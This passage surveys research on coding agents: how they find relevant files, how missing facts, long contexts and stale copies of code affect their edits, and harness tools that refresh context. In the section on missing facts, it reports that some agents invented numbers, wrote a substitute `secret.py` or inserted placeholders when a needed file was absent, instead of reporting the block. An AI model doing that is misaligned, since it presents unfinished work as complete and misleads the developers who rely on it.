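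More sophisticated search tools don't reliably help an agent find the necessary files. When GPT-5 was tested in five harnesses, the simplest, which offers only ordinary shell commands, had the highest F1 for finding those files, at 0.634. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, scored 0.403. But Prometheus solved the most problems, 51.2% against 47.2% for the simplest harness, so a more accurate selection of files doesn't guarantee a better fix.

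### Questions and changes in large systems

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models in Claude Code on 500 real questions from developers about 50 repositories, which averaged about 1,200 files each. Answers were graded against checklists of facts taken from the answers the developers had accepted. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 met every item on the checklist most often, but in only 27.5% of its answers.

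In one case, a user whose program crashed on Windows asked for a setting to change where it saved its logs, and GPT-5.2 wrote a plan for adding it. The program crashed because it created a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which requires special permission on Windows. The new setting would not have fixed the crash. The maintainer fixed it by making the program copy the file instead.

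Yang and colleagues sorted the low-scoring answers of three models by type of fault. The most common fault was misinterpreting code the agent had found, which accounted for 32.7% on average, while failing to find the relevant files accounted for 18.9%. These figures are approximate because one language model did the sorting and another wrote and applied the scoring checklists. A checklist based on one accepted answer may also mark down a different answer that works. The code stays fixed while the agent answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents revise their understanding.

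For large changes, finding all the relevant code becomes a bigger obstacle. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 design proposals to implement in systems such as the Python language. The systems averaged 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers who first implemented the proposals changed about 65 files for each one. The best agents, using Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks.

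Across the 28 combinations of language model and harness, agents looked at 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and edited 37% to 65% of them. The most common failure, according to Peng and colleagues, was reaching some of the right files but missing others. An agent can sometimes solve a task using different files from the developers', so these percentages may understate how many of the necessary files agents found.

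The researchers then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code went from solving 14% of tasks to 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode from 1% to 17%. These gains come only partly from knowing the existing system better, because the extra material also describes parts that the developers had yet to write, including design decisions that an agent would otherwise have to make itself.

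### Tracing a change to the code it affects

Agents may miss files partly because code shows what it depends on more clearly than what depends on it. In the shop program, the first line of `cart.py` names `catalog.py`, but nothing in `catalog.py` mentions `cart.py` or `receipt.py`. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) tested whether a language model could identify which other functions a given function calls. In a sample checked by hand, the model identified all of them correctly for 93.22% of the functions. The paper notes that tracing a function's callers is much harder for a language model. An agent needs to find those callers before it changes the function's behaviour.

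*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a system for predicting which code a change will affect. It combines Gemini 2.5 Flash with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Its best F1 score was 0.29 or 0.33, depending on how the researchers matched the answers.

A harness could supply some of these connections. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) describes ready-made maps of imports and calls that an agent can follow in both directions. Such a map would lead an agent from `catalog.py` through `cart.py` to `receipt.py`, but the agent would still have to realize that changing the price unit also requires changing the division by 100.

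## What happens when an agent lacks a fact its edit depends on?

Even an agent with a good map of a codebase has to write each edit from the facts it has at that moment. In August 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues tested the effect of missing facts by deliberately supplying some and withholding others. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about cause and effect than those of a benchmark that only records what agents happened to find.

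### Counting the missing facts

An edit usually depends on several facts that have to fit together. Suppose the shop now takes card payments through a popular payment library. The developer asks the agent to charge a $4.99 shipping fee, and the agent plans to add it inside `total`. The agent needs five facts to do this correctly, and the table shows where it could get each one.

| Fact | In the context | In parametric memory |
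|---|---|---|
| `total` adds up the basket | yes | no |
| The payment library expects whole cents | yes | yes |
| The payment library's name for the shipping field | no | yes |
| A monthly sales report also uses `total` and must exclude shipping | no | no |
| Customers who collect their order pay no shipping | no | no |

Context and memory supply two facts each, but they share one, so together they cover three of the five. The coherence debt is the remaining two. In symbols, for an edit *e*:

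D(e) = | C(e) \ (R ∪ K) |

C(e) is the set of facts the edit requires, R is the set of facts in the context when the agent writes, and K is the set in parametric memory. |C(e) \ (R ∪ K)| is the number of required facts that are in neither R nor K. Here the edit requires five facts, and R and K each contain two of them, with one in common, so 5 − (2 + 2 − 1) = 2 are missing.

Which facts the agent needs depends on how it makes the change. If it leaves `total` alone and adds the fee only when it charges the card, the sales report no longer matters and the debt falls to one. Even with a debt of zero, the edit can be wrong, because the agent may reason badly or two of its facts may contradict each other, as when a written standard requires one thing and the code does another.

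### Supplying facts and taking them away

If this account is right, an agent with neither source should fail, and giving it the facts should let it succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries so that neither source would contain the facts, then asked language models to update programs from version 1 to version 2 of each library. In Kestrix, the invented Python library, `strict = True` becomes `mode = 'strict'`. Each update had 12 requirements that a program could check.

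The models came from seven families: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Codex, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. With a description of the task but no files or tools, they met none of the requirements in any of the 154 updates. The researchers then put the list of changes and the old source files into the prompt for five of the families. Of 300 attempts, 299 met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12. The remaining attempt returned prose instead of files.

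The zero is unsurprising because nobody can guess an invented name, and the researchers treat this pair of results as calibration. A fifth invented library, Flareforge, is more interesting because its conventions resemble those of the real languages Rust and Elm. Five families most often met 3 of its 12 requirements with nothing supplied, so their knowledge of similar code partly made up for the missing facts.

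The researchers tested the models on a real library, Pydantic, which checks data in Python programs. The task was to migrate code from Pydantic version 1 to version 2, with 79 tests to check the result. Working from memory alone, the models passed the same 53 tests in 32 of 36 attempts. The researchers then renamed everything in the library without changing its behaviour, so that `BaseModel`, for example, became `RexBase`. After the renaming, models from all seven families passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 attempts. Those 24 tests cover ordinary application code, while the tests they failed depend on the renamed rules for validation and settings.

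Mohammadi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the models' knowledge of Pydantic has the same limits. Part of the agreement may be mechanical, since in a related experiment, programs with many renamed symbols often failed to load at all, and every such program got the same score. But the drop from 53 tests to 24 is hard to explain unless the models had relied on remembered names.

In the most controlled experiment, each task had eight independent groups of files, and each group depended on one arbitrary number stored in a file called `secret.py`. Four tests checked each group, so a perfect score was 32. The researchers removed the number from zero, two, four, six or eight groups, either by deleting the file or by replacing its contents with a useless stub of the same length. They also hid the tests, because the tests would have revealed the numbers.

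| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing number made exactly the four tests that depended on it fail. A separate version with 30 attempts gave almost the same averages, with 16.7 instead of 16. The researchers chose the affected groups at random because, when they chose the first few instead, an agent working in order met only broken groups, concluded that the rest were broken too, and stopped.

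The line is straight partly because the experiment used unrelated groups and numbers that nobody could infer. It does show that a missing fact in one group didn't disturb the agent's work on the others. The parts of real code are rarely this independent. In the shop, the fact that prices are in cents affects the catalogue, the basket and the receipt, so an agent that lacks only that fact could break all three.

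More effort didn't make up for missing facts. With half the numbers withheld, OpenAI's Codex agent scored 50%, as did Claude Opus, Fable and Sonnet in Claude Code, while Claude Haiku scored 53%. With all the numbers withheld, every agent scored zero. With everything available, Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens to reach a perfect score, compared with 459,000 for Opus.

### Guessing or reporting a block

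An agent that lacks a fact usually writes code anyway. When Mohammadi and colleagues deleted all eight files, some agents reported that they could not continue, some wrote their own `secret.py` with invented numbers, and others put made-up values or placeholders directly into the code.

| Language model and harness | Attempts | Reported a block | Created the missing file | Carried on without it |
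|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The four Claude models ran in the same harness, so the difference between eight blocks out of eight and one out of eight must come mostly from the language model. For GPT-5 and GLM-5.2, the harness changed as well, so the table can't separate its effect from the model's. The researchers excluded OpenCode from the experiment that withheld half the numbers because it searched the wrong folder, and the same fault could have affected the last row here. The rates are also rough because each model had only eight attempts, although another 96 attempts with Haiku gave a similar rate of 13.5%.

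A developer can answer a report such as "`secret.py` is missing, what value should I use?" in a minute. If the agent invents a value instead, the edit looks finished, and somebody has to find the invented value later.

These agents also had an unusually clear sign that something was missing, because the task referred to a number that appeared nowhere. By contrast, nothing in `cart.py` suggests that a sales report depends on it. An agent that reliably reports a missing file could therefore still fail to notice that it lacks a fact of this more ordinary kind. *LHAW* (2026), a study of tasks with incomplete instructions, concludes that current agents lack robust ways to recognise missing information and to judge when a question is worth the interruption. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives agents a separate phase in which they can question a simulated client before they write any code.

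Some models ask without such a phase. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 ordinary programming tasks with nobody able to reply. The model returned a question and no code in 38 of 150 sessions, including 20 of the 50 without a file of project instructions and 18 of the 100 with one. The file may have answered some of the questions the model would otherwise have asked, but McMillan did not test this.

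### Looking for missing facts in real repositories

Mohammadi and colleagues invented their tasks, so they knew which facts each edit needed. Nobody has a list of those facts for a real repository, so there they tried a substitute based on the files an agent reads. For each edited file, they calculated what share of the files that it imports, or that import it, the agent had read shortly before the edit. If `catalog.py` and `receipt.py` are the only such files for `cart.py`, an agent that changes `cart.py` after reading only `catalog.py` would score 0.5.

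On SWE-bench Verified, this score did not predict whether a run succeeded. Across 122 runs with several edits, the chance that it ranked a successful run above a failed one was about 0.49, and random guessing would give 0.5. An earlier version had reached 0.92, but only because information about the outcome had leaked into it.

One likely reason is that the language models know these popular repositories from training, and a log of the files an agent opened doesn't record what the model remembers. Imports are also a poor guide to what an edit needs. In the invented tasks, where the right answer was known, they captured only 40% of the true dependencies. Agents can also inflate the score by creating missing files themselves. When the researchers deleted every `secret.py`, agents wrote their own versions and read them back, and the score was a perfect 1.0 even though none of the original numbers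 was available. The score fell to zero only when the researchers excluded files the agent had written.

So the experiments show that removing facts causes failures, but not how often missing facts cause failures in everyday work. On some tasks, they may not be the main cause. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on real changes from three repositories and found that extra project notes made no measurable difference to correctness. The near misses Khatri examined came from mistakes in design and programming.

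### Does an agent forget what it has read?

People often explain an agent's mistakes by saying that it forgot something. Irwin's complaint that language models give too much weight to the most recent text is one version of this explanation. If the explanation were generally true, a fact should become less useful as more text follows it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by putting a number in the prompt, following it with irrelevant text, and ending with an instruction to use the number. Claude Sonnet, working as an agent, succeeded in all 24 attempts at every distance up to 128,000 characters, and failed in all 24 when the number was absent. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen3-Coder-30B had no tools and so could not reread the prompt, but they also succeeded every time at up to 200,000 characters.

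Perfect scores can hide a slight weakening, so the researchers made the task harder by asking for arithmetic on the number. Qwen's success rate dropped to between 8% and 19%, but it didn't decline steadily with distance and was highest at 32,000 characters. The distances are also short by current standards. At a typical four characters per token, 128,000 characters is about 32,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window.

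In a longer test, the agent read sixteen invariants once, in a single document. It then received up to 96 unrelated programming tasks, seeing each one only after finishing the previous one. (In earlier designs that showed all the tasks at once, an agent had read everything at the start and produced all the answers with a single command.) In all seven runs, the agent's code obeyed every invariant in every task, and the agent never reopened the document. The longest run reached about 140,000 tokens.

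These results count against the idea that facts simply fade, but in all these runs the facts stayed in the context. That isn't guaranteed once the harness compacts a long conversation or a new session begins. An agent that contradicts something it read two hours ago may no longer have the text, and that problem needs a different remedy from failing to use text that is still in the context.

Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. McMillan told Claude Code to start every function with the comment `// @tracked` and recorded 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical setup, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 67.7% of functions. The odds that it did so fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. If the chance starts at 80%, one such drop brings it to 79.1%, and ten bring it to about 69%.

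The decline was steep when the agent built a dashboard, but on average there was none when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis. The amount of instruction text doesn't seem to explain the decline, since Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well whether the instruction file had 25 lines or 500, and wherever the rule appeared in the file. Even in a task that needed only one function, where a decline over many functions was impossible, it left the comment out about 17% of the time.

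Whether a rule forbids or requires something may also affect how reliably a model follows it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave language models a list of rules at the start of a debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "never use bullet points" in 73% of its answers at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It always included a required incident number in those same answers. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule at any conversation length.

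Language models learn in training to use bullet points, and Gamage asked for a long incident report, a format that lends itself to them. A ban on bullet points has to overcome that habit, while an instruction to include a number does not. This could help explain why the sixteen invariants held up and the ban did not, though nobody has compared the two kinds of rule on the same coding agent. If that is the reason, "never store a price as a decimal" may be a riskier way to state the shop's invariant than "store every price in whole cents".

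### Longer contexts and competing facts

Other experiments found that long contexts make language models worse at using facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the inserted text, which hides it from the network but keeps the facts just as far from the question. They concluded that length alone reduces accuracy. The effect varied widely among larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space instead of text, Claude 3.5's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 67.6 percentage points, from 82.2%, while GPT-4o's fell by only 1.0. When GPT-4o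 wrote short Python functions, the same amount of blank space lowered its score by 3.1 points, from 68.3%.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the conclusion, at least for looking up a fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence filled the other 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of questions correctly. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, some giving a different code for the same river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Similar sentences about other things reduced accuracy far less than sentences giving different codes for the river.

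The way a language model weighs text offers an explanation. At each step, the network gives every earlier token a score *s*, and turns the scores into shares of a fixed total, called attention:

share of the fact = e^s(fact) / (e^s(fact) + sum of e^s over all other tokens)

Suppose the fact is one token with a score of 5, among a thousand irrelevant tokens that score −5 each. The fact contributes e^5, or about 148, and the irrelevant tokens contribute less than 7 in total, so the fact gets about 96% of the attention. If three rival statements also score 5, the fact's share drops to about 25%, although the text is barely longer. (These scores are invented, and a real network does this calculation many times in parallel.) In Liu's measurements, the attention on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' errors, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't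 change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

Liu also repeated the masking experiment. Masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, but leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Masking itself apparently reduces accuracy, perhaps because it creates gaps that were absent from the network's training. This weakens the best evidence that length alone is harmful but doesn't eliminate it, since blank space also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Liu's tests. All five models in the lookup experiment were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

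Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened long texts to a quarter of their length in two ways. One test scattered simple facts about who went where through passages from books. Cutting out the middle regardless of content lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.92 to 0.31. Removing only irrelevant text left it about the same, at 0.95 compared with 0.93. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't gain from removing irrelevant text either, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.33 to 0.43, so irrelevant text still hurt its performance.

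Strong models also struggle with lookalikes. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on word lists of about 128,000 tokens. The models did well on several simple searches but worse on harder versions, such as finding five neighbouring words in alphabetical order among decoys with just one pair swapped. This requires comparing words with each other, not just looking one up. A coding agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the search.

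Fixing a program also takes more than looking up a number. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave language models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file they needed, and asked for a fix in a single reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of the problems, although it had used a distant number without error in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues. GPT-5-nano solved none this way, but 31% when it worked as an agent, usually with fewer than 30,000 tokens of text.

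Length isn't the only difference in this comparison, because an agent can also run commands and correct its mistakes. Many of the single replies failed because they gave wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. The result is still a reason not to read too much into the distance test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring useful context length separately for each kind of work, since a model that can find one fact in 128,000 tokens may handle far fewer when a change depends on how several files relate.

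The location of irrelevant text may also matter. Mohammadi and colleagues added irrelevant text to the Pydantic migration. When it was in separate documents, which the agents could skip, it did no visible harm. Claude Code succeeded in two of three attempts and Codex in all three. When it was in the files the agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in one of six attempts and Codex in two of six. These samples are too small to prove much, but the results are consistent with the larger experiments.

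Some of the competing text a coding agent reads is its own earlier output. After the shop switches to tenths of a cent, an old printout of `catalog.py` and a new one may both give a price for the mug in the same format, but only the new one is correct.

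## Does an agent notice when its own edits make its knowledge out of date?

Reading code leaves it as it was, but an edit can make something the agent read earlier false. In September 2026, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, gave an example in which one edit does this and causes two other problems as well. A developer asks an agent to make a function called `load_config` check its input. The agent reads the function and its helper, `read_json`. It then rewrites the function to read a different file format, YAML, and to raise an error when a setting is missing. In simplified form:

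```python
# what the agent read
def load_config(path):
    return read_json(path)

# what the agent wrote
def load_config(path):
    config = yaml_io.load(path)
    if "port" not in config:
        raise ConfigError("port is missing")
    return config
```

The agent's first copy of `load_config` is now out of date. Its copy of `read_json` is still accurate but no longer useful, because nothing calls that function any more. The context is also missing two pieces of code that matter for the next edit: `yaml_io.load`, which does the new reading, and `start_server`, which calls `load_config` and now has to handle the error. A search for `load_config` would find that call, but the agent may not run one.

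### The context just before an edit

Sapunov's test of whether agents revise their maps has no published results, but Yu and colleagues did a related study of the text in an agent's context just before it edits. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks from SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which agents upgrade a project from one version to the next. They created a dataset called TraceBench by cutting the recordings of these runs at 403 points, each just before a burst of edits.

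At each point, fixed rules and a language model, GPT-5.4, sorted the text by comparing it with a reference solution. The needed code included the code to be edited, the definitions it uses, other code that must change with it, and any interface it must satisfy.

In the agent's context, 73.4% of the tokens were unnecessary for the next edit, and 72.3% of those were stale. About 53% of the context was therefore both unnecessary and stale. The context also lacked 58.5% of the tokens that were necessary for the edit.

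The context grew from an average of 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth, and the unneeded part grew from 4,400 to 23,000. The unneeded share rose only from 74% to 80%. The agent's own changes can't explain the initial 74%, because it hadn't edited anything yet. Editing seems to change the reason text is unneeded more than the share that is unneeded.

These percentages depend on the labels, which no person had reviewed. Code that would support a different correct solution counts as unneeded, and a file that the agent read twice counts twice. The missing 58.5% also isn't the share of facts the agent lacked, because Opus 4.8 may know some of the code from training and could still read a function such as `start_server` after the current edit.

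### Do stale records only accumulate?

Yu and colleagues argue that stale records can only pile up unless the harness removes them. A record is accurate when the agent reads it, and looking at more files doesn't change the code. Only a write can make the record false, and after that it stays in the context. If S(t) is the set of stale records at step t, the claim is

S(t) ⊆ S(t+1)

In words, every record that is stale now will still be stale at the next step.

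This doesn't follow, because an agent can undo an edit. Suppose it changes the mug's price from 1250 to 12500, sees a test fail and changes it back. The first printout of `catalog.py` was false after the first edit and is true again after the second. Yu and colleagues call a record stale when it no longer holds for the current code, so by their definition the set of stale records has shrunk. But the list of functions that have changed since the agent read them can only grow, and StateTape uses this list. After an exact revert, StateTape will therefore flag an accurate record, which wastes a little work but does no harm. The event log proposed by Mohammadi and colleagues behaves similarly, giving a file a new version number after every edit, even one that restores the old text.

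Agents abandon their own edits fairly often. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 29.1% of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final version. The agent probably overwrote some of these edits with new code rather than reverting them exactly. In five other runs, the agent produced a fix identical to the reference solution and later destroyed it.

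The argument also assumes that nobody else changes the code. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) found user changes in 59% of the recorded coding sessions it examined. It also tested agents by inserting small, wrong edits into the code they were working on, each with a message presenting it as the user's change. Across nine language models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The drop was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Outdated knowledge may explain only part of this drop, because the messages announced the changes and agents may have knowingly deferred to the user.

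### A stale copy is not yet a false belief

When the agent makes the change itself, its context contains both the edit and the old printout. Mohammadi and colleagues found that supplied facts stay usable, so the agent would go wrong only if it relied on the printout instead of the edit. That remains a risk because nothing in the printout marks it as obsolete.

An agent has a harder time noticing someone else's change than its own, because its context contains only the old version. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested this with 40 questions about a set of documents. They planted a false sentence in a document, let the agent read it, and then restored the original without telling the agent. A correct answer had to match the restored document. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

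| Language model | No warning | Warning that the file changed | Agent must view the change before answering | Harness repairs the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The first column is weak evidence of how well the models reason, since they had no cause to reread the document. The second is more informative. After a warning, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread a file, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. So a warning isn't enough if the agent never checks what changed. In the last column, Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, corrected small differences directly in the context. For larger ones, it removed the old text and made the agent reread the file. But it doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text.

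These agents only answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often stale text leads to a wrong edit. An older paper, *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing the agent's own edits. It gave agents 100 tasks that required coordinated changes to several files. The agents struggled to keep track of what they had already done, and one solved 43.9% more tasks when the harness supplied a description of the current state. Most of that work used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

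### How StateTape follows each edit

StateTape sits inside the harness and updates the context after every write:

1. It keeps a graph of the functions, methods and classes in the repository and the calls between them. After an edit, it re-examines only the files that changed.
2. It compares the graph before and after the edit. It notes every function whose text changed or that disappeared, and every function that gained or lost a call.
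3. It marks each record that covers one of these functions, if the agent read it before the change.
4. A smaller language model, the manager, decides what to do with each marked record. It can replace the text with the current code, replace it with a short note about what changed, replace an old test result with a reminder to run the test again, or keep the record. It can also remove accurate text that the task no longer needs.
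5. The manager follows calls outward from the changed functions, for at most two steps, and adds code that the next edit is likely to need.

In the opening example, StateTape replaces the old `load_config` with the new one, removes `read_json`, and adds `start_server` and `yaml_io.load`.

Tracking calls in step 2 catches changes that don't appear in a function's own text. Suppose a function calls `load()`, and the agent changes an import at the top of the file so that `load` comes from `yaml_io` instead of `json_io`. An old printout of the function still matches the file, but the function now does something else.

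The marking rule in step 3 needs no language model. For a record that the agent read at step s, StateTape marks it at step t if

functions(record) ∩ changed(s, t) ≠ ∅

That is, at least one function in the record has changed between the two steps. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule detects every stale copy of code, as long as a function's behavior depends only on its own text and its calls. They note that a constant defined outside any function breaks this condition.

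The shop's price list is such a constant. If the agent converts `PRICES` to tenths of a cent, no function's text or calls change, so the rule marks neither `total` nor `receipt`. The division by 100 in `receipt.py` is then wrong, and StateTape's guarantee doesn't cover this error. Invariants about units and formats often depend on shared data like this.

On TraceBench, StateTape removed 74.2% of the unneeded tokens and fetched 68.1% of the missing ones, but it also removed an average of 1,595 needed tokens at each point. The test somewhat favours StateTape, because StateTape's manager chooses which code to fetch by the same four rules that TraceBench uses to define needed code.

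### Does removing stale text help agents solve tasks?

Yu and colleagues compared StateTape with the unmodified agent and four other ways of managing the context. One hides older tool outputs, another summarizes the history, and a third has a language model delete text that looks useless. The fourth, CORVUS, supplies the current contents of every file the agent has read. The table shows the number of the 48 SWE-EVO tasks each agent solved, converted from percentages.

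| Language model | Unmodified agent | Best of the four other methods | StateTape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 28 | 29 | 30 |

StateTape improved on the unmodified agent by an average of 4.9 percentage points on SWE-EVO, 2.7 on SlopCodeBench and 3.3 on SWE-bench Pro, all of which require many edits. On SWE-EVO, though, it beat the best alternative by only one task with every model. Chance alone can produce a gap that small. When Tan and colleagues ran each of their models three times on the same 200 tasks, the standard deviation of a model's score was as high as 3.5 points. Still, StateTape had the highest score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, which would be surprising if it made no difference.

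The full system also fetches missing code, so its gains can't all come from removing stale text. A version without the manager tests the effect of stale text more directly, because it refreshes or removes every marked record but doesn't look for unread callers. With Claude Sonnet 5, this version gained an average of 2.9 points over the unmodified agent, compared with 4.9 for the full system. Hiding old tool outputs, whether or not they were stale, gained only 0.8 points. This suggests that the benefit of replacing stale text doesn't come only from shortening the context, but the differences are small, and nobody tested removing the same amount of accurate text.

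Results for CORVUS on its own point to a weaker effect. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of files the agent has asked for and inserts their current contents before each step, so each file appears at most once and always in its latest version. In tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, agents used 9% to 50% fewer input tokens, but the share of tasks they solved changed by between −1.22 and +1.39 percentage points.

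If stale copies of files had caused many failures on these tasks, removing them should have helped more. Agents may usually recover from stale copies by rereading the files, which takes extra steps. With Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of the unmodified agent's file reads were repeats, some of them after an edit. Many coding agents also edit by specifying the text to replace, so an edit based on a stale copy often fails immediately and prompts the agent to look again.

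*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that records when the agent last read each file and rejects an edit if the file has changed since then. This protects other people's changes to that file. But it wouldn't stop an agent from editing `receipt.py` based on an outdated understanding of `catalog.py`, because the check covers only the file being edited.

For several agents working at once, *CoAgent* (2026) proposes notifying an agent when another changes something the first has read, then letting the first decide whether its plan still holds. This avoids needless rework, since many changes won't affect the plan. But the approach depends on the agent investigating the notice, which GLM 5.2 often failed to do in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

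### Search results from two versions at once

An agent that rereads a file gets its current text, but many agents also use search tools that answer from an index, a prepared record of the repository's contents and how they connect. The tool has to update this index after an edit, and until it finishes, an answer may combine new text with old connections. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, November 2026) calls this mixed-revision context.

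Suppose the agent renames `total` to `basket_total`, updates `receipt.py` to match, and then looks up `receipt` with a search tool. The tool returns the function's current text from the file, which calls `basket_total`, but takes the list of calls from its index, which still shows a call to `total`. The result combines new text with an old list of calls, and no version of the program ever contained both. An agent could waste time looking for the call to `total`, or "repair" it by restoring the old function.

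Shi's remedy is to publish only complete revisions. The tool prepares the new text, function names and connections in the background, then switches to all of them at once. Until the switch, a query either waits or gets an answer entirely from the old version. This requires the tool to take source text from a stored copy that belongs to the same version as the index, not from the live files. The tool also logs unfinished updates so that it can complete them after a crash. Shi killed the program partway through an update in 300 tests, and it recovered the complete new version every time.

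Shi compared the two approaches in Codetrip, a code search tool, by editing a Go project called Gin and sending queries immediately afterwards. When the tool combined live text with its existing index, one of 150 trials produced a mixed answer and another produced an invalid one. When it used complete revisions, none of the 150 trials produced either. A difference of two could be chance, so the main reason to trust complete revisions is their design, which rules out mixed answers as long as the program works correctly.

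Codetrip gave the mixed answer less than a millisecond after the edit and caught up within about three quarters of a second. A language model would usually take longer than that to make its next request. Other tools may take longer to catch up. In the same renaming test, CodeGraph 1.5.0 and codebase-memory-mcp 0.9.0 each gave mixed answers in all 30 trials before catching up, and codebase-memory-mcp stays out of date until someone triggers an update. Shi didn't test whether mixed answers lead agents to make worse edits.

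An update can finish without an error and still leave the index wrong. To save time, tools often repair only the parts of an index that an edit affects. *CodeNib* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from StateTape's, compared such repairs with indexes rebuilt from scratch. Repairs to the graph of functions and their connections finished without an error on all 24 code changes in one test set, but matched the rebuilt graph on only 13. Updates to a second index, which finds code by similarity of meaning, matched on 27 of 30. CodeNib therefore allows the fast graph repair only in repositories where it has proved reliable. The search tool in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) uses a simpler precaution: it leaves deleted files out of its results and flags files whose index entries are out of date.

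## Can written notes carry an understanding of the system between sessions?

Refreshing an agent's context helps only until the session ends. Goedecke expects the next big innovation in coding agents to be a way for them to keep a theory of the codebase for longer. For now, developers mostly rely on written notes.

- Instruction files, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, hold commands, conventions and warnings. The harness loads them at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.
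- Design records explain why a team built something the way it did. An agent usually opens them only when a task calls for it.
- Some agents write their own summaries of what they did and learned.
- A memory store is a searchable collection of records from earlier sessions. Software picks the records that seem relevant to the new task and adds them to the context.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists five agents that write their own lasting memory, including Codex and Gemini CLI, and five that write none, including OpenHands.

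A useful entry for the shop program might look like this:

```markdown
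## Prices
- Prices in `catalog.py` are whole cents. Decimal dollars caused rounding errors.
- `receipt.py` divides by 100. If the unit changes, change both files.
- The monthly sales report also uses `total`. Don't add fees there.
```

The last line supplies a fact the agent lacked when it added the shipping fee. But once the shop switches to tenths of a cent, the first two lines are wrong. An agent that trusts them in a later session would enter a new $20 bowl as 2000, and the shop would sell it for $2.

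### Does a note have to hold a whole theory?

Naur thought documentation could never carry the theory of a program. One reply is that a note only needs to supply the facts that the next edit depends on and that the agent would otherwise lack (its coherence debt). Goedecke similarly argues that documentation helps a little and that every programmer's mental model leaves out some detail anyway.

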